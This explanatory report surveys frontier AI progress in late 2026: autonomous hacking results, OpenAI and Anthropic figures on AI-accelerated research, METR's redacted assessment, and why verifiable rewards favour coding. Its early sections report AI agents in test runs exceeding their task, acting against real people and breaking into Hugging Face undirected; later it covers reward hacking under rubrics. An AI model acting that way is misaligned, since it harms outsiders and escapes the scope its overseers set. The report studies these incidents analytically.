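In a small number of AISI's own test runs, agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI had given them internet access because a real attacker would have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring runs in real time before resuming most of the tests.

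These incidents are the best evidence that hacking skill carries over from simulations to systems not built for testing. Hugging Face is a technology company with valuable data to protect, and the agents got in without a person directing them to. They also worked together in large numbers, an ability that no published range measures. But the incidents can't be used to calculate a success rate, because nobody has published how many outside systems the agents tried and failed to enter.

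People are also deliberately using AI for attacks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that AI companies have caught criminals and government-linked groups using their tools to help with hacking. In November Google found an exposed server with an attacker's framework for finding flaws and turning them into weapons. Engadget also attributes to AI an attack that took some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline for days. None of these reports establishes how much of the work the AI did, which matters because a skilled attacker using a model to write code faster is a much smaller change than a model attacking alone.

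### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous skills under its Preparedness Framework, a policy that ties safeguards to levels of capability. In February 2026, as a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the High level for hacking. On 7 August it said it could not rule out the top level, Critical, for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model for hacking.

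In the 2025 version of the framework, a model could reach Critical in two ways. One was to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real systems without human help. The other was to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. Zero Energy resembles the second, since the models received a goal but no method and faced a hardened network. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models.

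A developer that rates its own model has mixed incentives. A high rating has drawbacks, such as OpenAI restricting Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, but it also advertises the model to security customers. AISI's tests therefore matter, although they used a simulated range and the framework's first criterion refers to real systems.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models, and they have some advantages. They can read their own source code and test it before release, and AI companies have so far given them early access to the strongest tools. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that took part in Glasswing, claimed that frontier models did the equivalent of a year's testing of its defences in under three weeks. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, AISI and the NCSC recommend using AI to strengthen systems, detect and investigate attacks,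 and automate the response.

Repair is the weak point for defenders, who have to fix a flaw on every machine because an attacker needs only one where it still works. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, far more than open-source maintainers had patched of the flaws it found in their projects. The comparison is loose, because an internal issue may be a simple setting, but an organisation that controls its code and pays its engineers can clearly act faster than volunteers.

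The time to fix flaws is also shrinking. From January 2027, Anthropic will give software makers 30 days to fix a serious flaw before publishing it, down from 90, because it expects that other models will increasingly find any flaw that one model can, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws, is moving to 60 days and then to 30. The NCSC now tells organisations to patch within hours rather than days.

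Restricting the strongest models delays the spread of their hacking skills only for a limited time. AISI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, trail the frontier by four to six months. Haigh therefore expects open models to match Astra's hacking skills during 2027. RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that if both sides have comparable tools, the advantage will shift to areas where people still contribute, such as niche skills, attacks that involve physical equipment, and insiders.

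Whether attackers or defenders gain more overall is still unclear. Epoch AI notes that many defenders can search for flaws in parallel, which favours well-funded defenders of important software. A hospital or small manufacturer that runs old systems benefits little until someone installs the fixes. AI probably makes the best-protected organisations safer and the rest easier to attack.

### Are long covert operations further off?

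In published tests, AI does better at exploiting known flaws than at running whole operations. In spring 2026, Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on two standard benchmarks, Cybench and CyberGym. On CyScenarioBench, where a model must complete an attack from beginning to end, it finished 29.2% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5, finished 36.7%. Zero Energy suggests that this gap narrowed quickly over the following months, at least for attacks that last a day or two.

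The published ranges hardly test stealth. An agent in The Last Ones can set off every alarm without consequence, and in Zero Energy no person would have responded to one. A spy who breaks into a network may want to stay for months, adapting as the defenders change passwords and replace machines. The longest typical run on Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's, lasted under two days. The agents that managed shops for months lost track of their own rules and orders, and an agent on a months-long intrusion could make similar mistakes. The shop agents were weaker models, though, and better record-keeping helped them.

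The Hugging Face attack gives only weak evidence about how well AI agents can stay hidden. Hugging Face disclosed the attack within five days of its start, so the agents didn't stay hidden for long, but nothing in METR's account of their motives suggests that they were trying to. The agents' own developer, which could in principle read everything they wrote, did not trace the attack to them until four days after Hugging Face announced it.

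Speed may also make stealth less important. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median pace, an attack that began on a Friday evening would be over by Saturday morning, before many companies had anyone at work to notice it. That may be enough time to steal data or shut down a system, but an attacker who wants lasting control of a network would still have to contend with staff when they return on Monday.

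## How much of AI research can AI do?

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones, so their internal records show how well AI does at a whole technical job. Much of AI research is coding, which models are good at, but someone also has to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean. If AI could do all of this work, progress would no longer depend on how many good researchers a company can hire. "AI R&D acceleration" means how much faster AI improves because AI systems help develop it.

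By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing almost half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier rate. People still supplied most of the ideas. Nearly all the figures come from the companies' own records, and outsiders could check only some of them.

### What OpenAI's agents finish on their own

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. To measure progress, it groups the tasks its researchers give to agents by how long a person would probably need. An AI classifier then judges whether the agents succeeded.

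According to newer figures OpenAI published in November, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. The odds of success grew 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones in seven months, which is about six- to ninefold a year. METR's benchmark data implied about sixfold a year for software, so by this measure agents are improving at real research work at least as fast as on benchmarks.

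Success varied greatly by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian-language *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work at OpenAI | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
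| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

Surprisingly, the lowest success rate is for writing code. This could be because serving code has to work inside a large private system and run efficiently, while monitoring a training run may only require noticing that something has gone wrong. The tasks in each row may also differ in length and difficulty. Strong results on coding benchmarks don't mean that agents can write every kind of software an AI company needs.

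The trend could also be misleading. OpenAI warns that researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. The figures understate progress if researchers moved on to harder requests, and overstate it if they learned which requests agents handle well. The September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months.

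OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful. In October, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from $1,500 in September. At October's rate, that would be about $600,000 over 250 working days. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its people, to keep the agents for three months. These answers measure how much staff like the tools, which may differ from how much the tools speed up research.

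### Is the real time horizon only 16 minutes?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that such records contradict forecasts made from benchmarks. He estimates that the time horizon for real work at an 80% success rate is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Forecasters often convert a model's ECI score into a time horizon, counting about five points as one doubling of the horizon. Naam calculates that this method overestimates the real horizon 41-fold at Google and 33-fold at OpenAI, which implies that it predicts horizons of roughly six and nine hours.

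His 16-minute figure for OpenAI is already adjusted in AI's favour. He raised OpenAI's own figure because some requests from researchers may have been ambiguous or impossible, and because agents' tools sometimes fail.

OpenAI's October percentages allow a rough check. Suppose tasks in the two groups typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges. Fitting a curve like METR's to the 46% and 35% success rates then gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. This matches Naam's adjusted figure without needing any adjustment. His unadjusted figure was lower, so agents probably fail at short tasks more often than the curve predicts, as they would if some requests were impossible regardless of length.

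The 80% horizon depends heavily on how many requests are impossible. If one in ten is impossible, an agent that completes 80% of the possible requests completes 72% of all requests, and the October curve reaches 72% at 32 minutes. If one in five is impossible, the horizon is 56 minutes, and the benchmark-based forecast would still be about nine times too long. Naam is therefore right that the gap is large, but the factor of 33 is not a precise measure of it.

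Part of the gap may come from how people measure task length. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the project, OpenAI would rate the same task as much shorter than METR would. A full tenfold difference would reduce the 33-fold gap to about 3-fold. Many impossible requests could account for the rest, though both corrections would have to be near the top of their plausible range.

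Naam's other claim, that real horizons are growing much more slowly than forecast, depends heavily on the success rate he chose. The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. By October the 50% horizon had grown to 133 minutes, doubling every five months, which is close to the trend on benchmarks. The 80% horizon grew by only about four minutes, a rate of one doubling every 19 months. The two grew at different rates because agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length.

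These are rough estimates based on two rounded percentages for each month, and the 80% horizons are much shorter than the shortest tasks in the data. The 50% horizon is more relevant to researchers who can run several agents and quickly discard the bad results.

### Who has the ideas?

OpenAI also asked its staff where the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from. Those working on safety and on post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes how a model behaves) credited people with all of them. Researchers in pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, had developed some solutions jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. Staff thought they were still better than AI at choosing research directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing. One was sure their judgement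 was better than AI's, but not that it would stay better for long.

Records of what agents do fit these answers. In OpenAI's September data, agents were doing more of every type of research work than in January, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of what they wrote. That small share may partly reflect habit, since researchers don't usually ask an agent to set their priorities. Low use is therefore weaker evidence of inability than a failed test would be.

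METR had AI systems design evaluations, which test what other AI systems can do, and reported in its 20 November update that none of them were useful. Designing a test means deciding what is worth measuring, and a program can't easily check that decision.

Anthropic's own index looks more impressive. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, with people supervising, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index may reflect their blind spots, as the AI judge's ratings of freelance projects did. Claude can also lead a piece of work without having chosen it. Anthropic staff told METR in the autumn that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

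Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers and AI safety organisation 80,000 Hours, projects from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly do almost all of it by the end of that year. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the projection with approval in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors). The projection assumes that the remaining work is as easy to hand over as the work Claude already leads. That seems doubtful, because Anthropic probably handed over the easiest work first.

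### Why faster tasks don't make research equally fast

Even large gains on most tasks can leave the whole project moving only a few times faster, because the remaining work still takes as long as before. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, the overall speed-up is:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If 80% of the work in a 100-hour project goes ten times faster, those 80 hours shrink to 8, while the other 20 stay the same. The project then takes 28 hours, so it is 3.6 times as fast. The unchanged work rises from 20% of the total time to 71%.

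| Share of work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Making AI another ten times faster at the 80% of the work it already helps with would raise the overall speed-up from 3.6 times to 4.8 times. Extending the original tenfold gain to 95% of the work would raise it to 6.9 times. Progress at planning and judgement therefore matters more for the speed of research than further progress at coding. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

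Checking an agent's work and redoing its failed tasks also take time. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person starts from scratch if the agent fails. With OpenAI's March success rate of 23%, the average time per task is 2.8 hours, barely less than working alone. At October's 46%, it is 2.1 hours, a 1.4-fold speed-up. This calculation leaves out the option of helping a stuck agent finish. It also assumes that checking catches every mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents sometimes hand in work that looks complete but needs substantial correction.

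Measuring productivity by the amount of code people produce can make the gain look much bigger. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company said this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts the amount of code and not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used several standard economic models to estimate what the eightfold increase implies, assuming that the new code is as good as the old and no more long-winded. Under all of them, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. The assumption matters a great deal, because if AI takes twice as many lines to do the same thing, the eightfold increase is really fourfold. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree and that Claude has checked the mathematics but no second person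 has.

Researchers who get twice as much done may not double the pace of progress, because experiments also need computing power. If progress depended equally on researchers' work and computing power, doubling only researchers' work would make progress 1.4 times as fast (the square root of two). In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power also grew a lot over that period, so the company can't say how much of the rise is due to agents.

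### METR's estimate for Anthropic

To measure the combined effect of all this, METR looked at how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. It published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

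Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. METR had thought a clear acceleration unlikely, because each further improvement in AI tends to be harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing power.

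The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The result relies on models that the public can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Including new internal models raised the estimate above the 1.7 that Anthropic published with Haiku 5.5. Mowshowitz points out that a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in speed, could explain the results from the public models alone. The internal models make that explanation much harder to defend.

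When METR counted models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, so some of its apparent acceleration would come from a baseline that was too low. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores misleading. Naam favours a simpler explanation for the public record, that Anthropic started behind the other leading companies and caught up.

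OpenAI's internal version of the index also suggests a smaller change. It has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 1.2 times as fast as Epoch AI's public index, which has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. The comparison is loose because the two indexes combine different benchmarks and cover different periods. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents also ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked, so any speed-up they cause may have only begun to show in the index.

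The choice of benchmarks may explain some of the difference between companies. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd could not get a clear account of how the indexes differ, but his best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while advanced mathematics drives more of Epoch's. If Claude is improving most at coding, an index weighted towards coding will rise faster. METR warns that AECI focuses on tasks with checkable answers, so Claude may not be improving twice as fast at the messy work that makes up most jobs.

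### AI or spending?

METR's rough guess is that AI is causing about 80% of the current acceleration. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9 in the 1.9 estimate, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR calls the share substantially uncertain and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It is confident that training compute, the computing power used to train the models, did not start growing faster.

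The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano dispute the cause. According to Naam, they found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, and that it is still unclear how much of the gain came from AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without its training compute growing any faster.

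Spending on AI agents also blurs the distinction. If a researcher uses $2,400 of agent time a day, an economist can correctly count it as a larger input, and METR can correctly count the resulting work as AI speeding up research. The difference matters for forecasts because a speed-up that depends on rapidly growing spending will end when spending stops growing, while one that comes from better models might continue on a constant budget. To separate the two, researchers would need to know how much research each dollar of agent time produces, and neither company has published that.

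In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, far more than METR's estimate implies. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into their answers. Even an accurate answer would describe one person's work, not the whole company's. By the formula above, speeding up 55% of the work twelvefold would double the speed of the whole, so the polls and METR's estimate could both be roughly right.

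METR also listed reasons why its estimate might be too high or too low, which appear in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of its summary. Anthropic's growth in 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress within a year, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the project and was not confident.

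### How much could outsiders check?

Anthropic gave METR access to much more information than the public has. METR's full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but let METR state its overall conclusions and say where they depended on the missing material. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

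Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details are commercially sensitive and that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. The second reason has some merit, because showing others how to speed up would increase the risk METR was assessing. But it would also justify hiding almost any evidence of this kind, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

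Naam thinks Anthropic should publish success rates for real tasks, as OpenAI does and Google has begun to do. These rates would reveal little about how to train a model. OpenAI's figures are detailed, but the public can't audit them, because OpenAI's own classifier grades sessions that readers can't inspect. For Anthropic, the public has an outside verdict with most of the best evidence missing.

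In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that its section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to estimate how much AI helps them.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than twofold. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.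 It concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The difference between just under and just over two matters because Anthropic uses a threshold of this kind as an early warning of dangerous automation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic now appears to have crossed its line for "dramatic acceleration".

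## Why are coding, mathematics and hacking ahead?

The areas where AI is furthest ahead nearly all have answers that a computer can check, such as whether a program runs, a proof holds or an exploit works. Many researchers think this explains the lead. Others point to the huge amount of code and mathematics that models learn from, the priorities of AI companies, or people's habit of judging AI by what humans find easy.

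These explanations lead to different forecasts. If AI lags at other work because companies haven't tried hard to improve it, the lag could end soon after they do. If it lags because nobody can check that work well enough to train AI on it, the lag could last much longer.

### How a model learns from a check

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. When a program checks what worked, researchers call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Karpathy, whom Willison (2025) quotes, described it as the major new stage of training in 2025.

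To train a model to repair software, a developer gives it a faulty program and withholds a set of unit tests, small programs that each check one behaviour. The model makes several attempts, which differ because its output is partly random. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of whether agents can keep building on their own code, uses this rule. For tasks that involve speeding up a program, it gives a 1 only if the program produces correct output and reaches a set speed.

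In a simple version of the method, training then makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to:

A = r − b

Here r is the attempt's reward and b is the average reward of all eight. If two attempts pass, b is 0.25, so the successes get 0.75 and the failures get −0.25. The model becomes more likely to repeat the steps taken in the successful attempts. The developer can repeat this over thousands of tasks without anyone reading the attempts.

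If all eight attempts fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing, so it must already succeed sometimes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) formally describes the same limit, that standard training can't reach an answer the model had no chance of producing. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model working in Dafny, a language whose programs a computer can prove correct, had an average reward of only 0.022 before training. The researchers gave partial credit for programs that compiled but weren't proved. This gave the model something to learn from, but it also meant that a rising reward didn't show that the model was getting better at proofs.

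Like unit tests, proof checkers and exploits supply this signal. Lean accepts or rejects a proof, and in a capture-the-flag exercise the attacker either retrieves the hidden text or doesn't. In another passage that Willison quotes, Karpathy says that to practise a task, a model must be able to start again, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each.

A decision about whom to hire as a shop manager meets none of these conditions. Nobody can rerun the year with the other candidate, and the shop's profit also depends on its rent, its competitors and luck. Suppose that tests pass 95% of good repairs and 10% of bad ones, while good hires lead to a profitable year 55% of the time and bad hires 45%. These numbers are made up, but the number of results needed to tell good work from bad grows roughly in proportion to:

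n ∝ (a(1 − a) + c(1 − c)) / (a − c)²

Here, a is the pass rate for good work and c is the pass rate for bad work. The formula gives 0.19 for the repairs and 49.5 for the hires, so a model would need about 260 times as many hires as repairs to learn the same amount. Each hire would take a year, while a test takes seconds.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes this as a general rule, "verifier's law": the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and most of them are easy to check. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei says, a benchmark that was hard to check would have struggled to become popular. There is no comparable record of progress on tasks that people can't check easily.

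### Checks also help during the work

Ryan Greenblatt points out in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) that checks help after training as well as during it. An agent that can test its own work can write tests, fix whatever fails and keep working for days.

Checking and retrying steps can help an agent finish many more jobs. By the formula for whole jobs in an earlier section, an agent that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time finishes only 12% of jobs. If it can recognise a failed step and make up to three attempts in total, it gets each step right 99.9% of the time and finishes 98% of jobs. This assumes a perfect check and independent attempts, so the real benefit is smaller.

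Greenblatt compares tasks that an agent can check for itself with tasks that only its trainer can check, such as an exam question with a hidden answer key. He thinks performance differs much more between these two kinds of task than between the second kind and work that is hard for anyone to check. If he is right, much of the lead in coding comes from agents being able to check their work during the task, and better training in other fields wouldn't reproduce that advantage.

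Greenblatt's evidence includes his own experiments in early 2026. He had agents work almost autonomously on two large software projects, and judged that they did three to twelve months' worth of useful work, though the code quality was low. A similar set-up made between a few days' and just over a week's progress on an AI research task that needed good ideas for improving something already well optimised. He kept the task details private, so nobody else can check these estimates.

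### Data

Models also have much more training material in some fields than in others. Programmers often publish their code along with the bug reports, the discussion and the eventual fix, and mathematical proofs include their reasoning. Much of a nurse's or manager's work happens in conversation, and meeting notes rarely record why people rejected the other options.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that AI's abilities are uneven mainly because it progresses quickly where training data and ways of measuring performance are both plentiful, and stalls where they are scarce. Most training data shows what people produced but little of how they thought, so the paper proposes collecting eye movements, recordings of people thinking aloud, and brain activity. Data probably helps with hacking too, since Greenblatt attributes part of AI's strength there to detailed knowledge of the field.

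But plentiful data doesn't guarantee a lead. There is more ordinary prose than code or proofs, yet Mollick finds AI poor at long-form writing. The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, thinks AI is great at essays and credits the huge databases of human writing it learned from. Mollick may be right about long texts and Hanson about shorter ones. But even if Hanson is right, training on all that prose has produced good essays but nothing comparable to AI's success on FrontierMath's research-level problems.

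AI companies can buy some of the missing data by paying experts to demonstrate or mark work. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, thinks this data is behind most of today's progress. On the page for his debate with Greenblatt (*Ryan Greenblatt*, Dwarkesh Podcast), he says he has expected it to be a bottleneck for AI that improves itself. If he is right, other fields will catch up one at a time, as companies pay for their data.

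### What AI companies choose to work on

Daniel Paleka, an AI researcher, argues in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate one job, its own research, because progress there speeds up all later progress. Automating teaching or accounting doesn't have that effect, so to a first approximation companies have reason to do so early only to earn money or raise capital.

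Paleka divides the history of AI into three phases. At first, researchers built each system for a specific task. From about 2019 to 2023, companies trained larger and larger models on data from across the internet, and the models got better at almost everything without anyone targeting particular skills. Since then, companies have gone back to improving specific skills deliberately, with carefully chosen data and practice tasks, so a skill that nobody works on improves much less than it would have in the second phase.

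He therefore expects a year or two in which public models perform far below their potential on work unrelated to AI research. Automation would be fairly steady for AI researchers, because the industry focuses fully on automating their work throughout, and more abrupt for teachers and novelists.

Benchmarks can overstate the effect of these priorities. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of the tasks in METR's suite that take people 1.5 to 3.5 hours are hacking exercises or machine learning engineering. OpenAI has openly targeted both skills, and any company can buy similar tasks from data suppliers such as Scale, Mercor and Surge. Part of the rise in measured time horizons could therefore come from training on the kinds of task METR uses.

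Commercial demand favours coding as well. Programmers already work in text, are well paid, and can often tell within minutes whether a tool's output works, so a coding tool can sell before it is fully reliable. But demand doesn't explain the lead in mathematics, since Hanson notes that the world buys very little mathematical consulting. It also doesn't explain the lag in law and finance. Both are lucrative, but nearly every model scored zero in them on GDPx, a very hard test, at its launch.

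### The human yardstick

AI's abilities look uneven partly because we compare them with people's. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. To explain this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, he argued that evolution had spent a billion years refining how animals see and move, making people so good at walking that it feels easy, but had only recently produced abstract thought.

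Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested the paradox, and that it mostly reflects which problems AI researchers find interesting. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as playing noughts and crosses, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or deciphering lost scripts. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, which makes human and computer difficulty look like opposites.

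Narayanan is right that Moravec's paradox can't predict which skill AI will acquire next. Computer vision was a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines until deep learning made rapid progress on it around 2012.

The way coding ability is measured may also exaggerate the lead. METR's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and much software work takes people a long time because it has many routine parts. An agent can get through such work quickly, which makes its horizon look long. But even if this measure exaggerates the lead in coding, it can't explain why the same agents can take over simulated company networks but order eggs for a café that has no stove.

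### What happens when researchers test these explanations

If checks drive progress, better checks should produce larger gains, and one experiment fits this. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), researchers trained small models to pick the best of several answers, and the models improved more in mathematics than in code. The researchers attribute this partly to unit tests, which are less reliable than checks of mathematical answers. A faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests, and a correct one can fail because of its formatting.

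One researcher searched for the cause directly, using METR's own tasks, and found almost nothing. The researcher placed GPT-5.4 in each task's environment and had it rate the task on about 25 properties, such as whether an agent could easily check its score, whether the task resembled typical training tasks, and whether it needed new ideas. The researcher then averaged the results of four models released between late 2025 and early 2026 and compared their success rate on each task with the rate predicted from its length. If checkability or familiarity explained the lead, the models should have done better than predicted on tasks with those properties.

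Of the task properties tested, only whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew helped predict which software tasks AI finds hard. The effect was barely statistically significant, and only on one of three measures. The test was weak because METR's tasks are all software tasks that a program can score, so they differ little in how checkable they are. A property that separates coding from management might not separate one coding task from another. The researcher still thinks AI's uneven profile is real, and suspects that it depends on familiarity and on whether an agent can improve its work in small steps. The result is evidence against any simple formula for predicting which software tasks AI will find hard, but it is weak evidence about the gap between software and other work.

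Some skills have lagged even though their results are easy to check, which suggests that checkability isn't the only cause. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people keep a sharp advantage on puzzles where familiarity can't help, though one of the studies behind this claim is contested. The visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 are easy to score, yet Morris and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on them than the average person. Its successor then overtook people. AI's skill at operating a desktop computer was also about two years behind its coding in 2025, even though programs can score many desktop tasks, but it then improved quickly. Checkable results seem to allow fast progress on a skill, but only once someone works on it.

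Robots are a weaker counterexample. Anyone can see whether a robot folded a shirt, but trial and error is so slow for robots that the task still doesn't meet one of Karpathy's conditions.

### Training without an automatic check

If checks are the bottleneck, AI companies might get around it by writing checklists, known as rubrics, for work that no program can score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard method. Each item on the list has a weight, another AI model judges whether the answer meets it, and the reward is:

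R = (weight of good points present + weight of bad points avoided) / total weight

For the brilliant doctor who doesn't fit the hospital's culture, a rubric might give 5 points for recognising the conflict, 3 for proposing a trial period, and 2 for not inventing facts. An answer that misses only the trial period gets a reward of 7 out of 10. But the reward only approximates quality, so a model can learn to mention everything on the list without giving better advice.

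Writing good rubrics is also difficult. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, found that open-ended questions lead to vague rubrics. Simply narrowing the questions introduced invented references that no model could verify, so every answer failed and training had no signal. The team instead rewrote each question as a specific scenario, based on key points from a stronger model.

The gains so far are modest. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that this kind of training raised a small model's average score on instruction-following tasks from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of perfect answers from 21 to 30 out of 81. The researchers chose the best version of the model using the same 81 tasks, so these gains are probably overstated.

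*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) has better evidence on whether checkable training helps with open-ended work. It varied both the questions that small models practised on and the source of the reward, either an automatic checker or a reward model, which is an AI trained to predict which answers people prefer. Practising on ordinary chat questions with a reward model improved mathematics nearly as much as practising on mathematics with a checker. But answers to open-ended questions improved a lot only with the reward model, and with a checker the gains levelled off whichever questions the models practised on.

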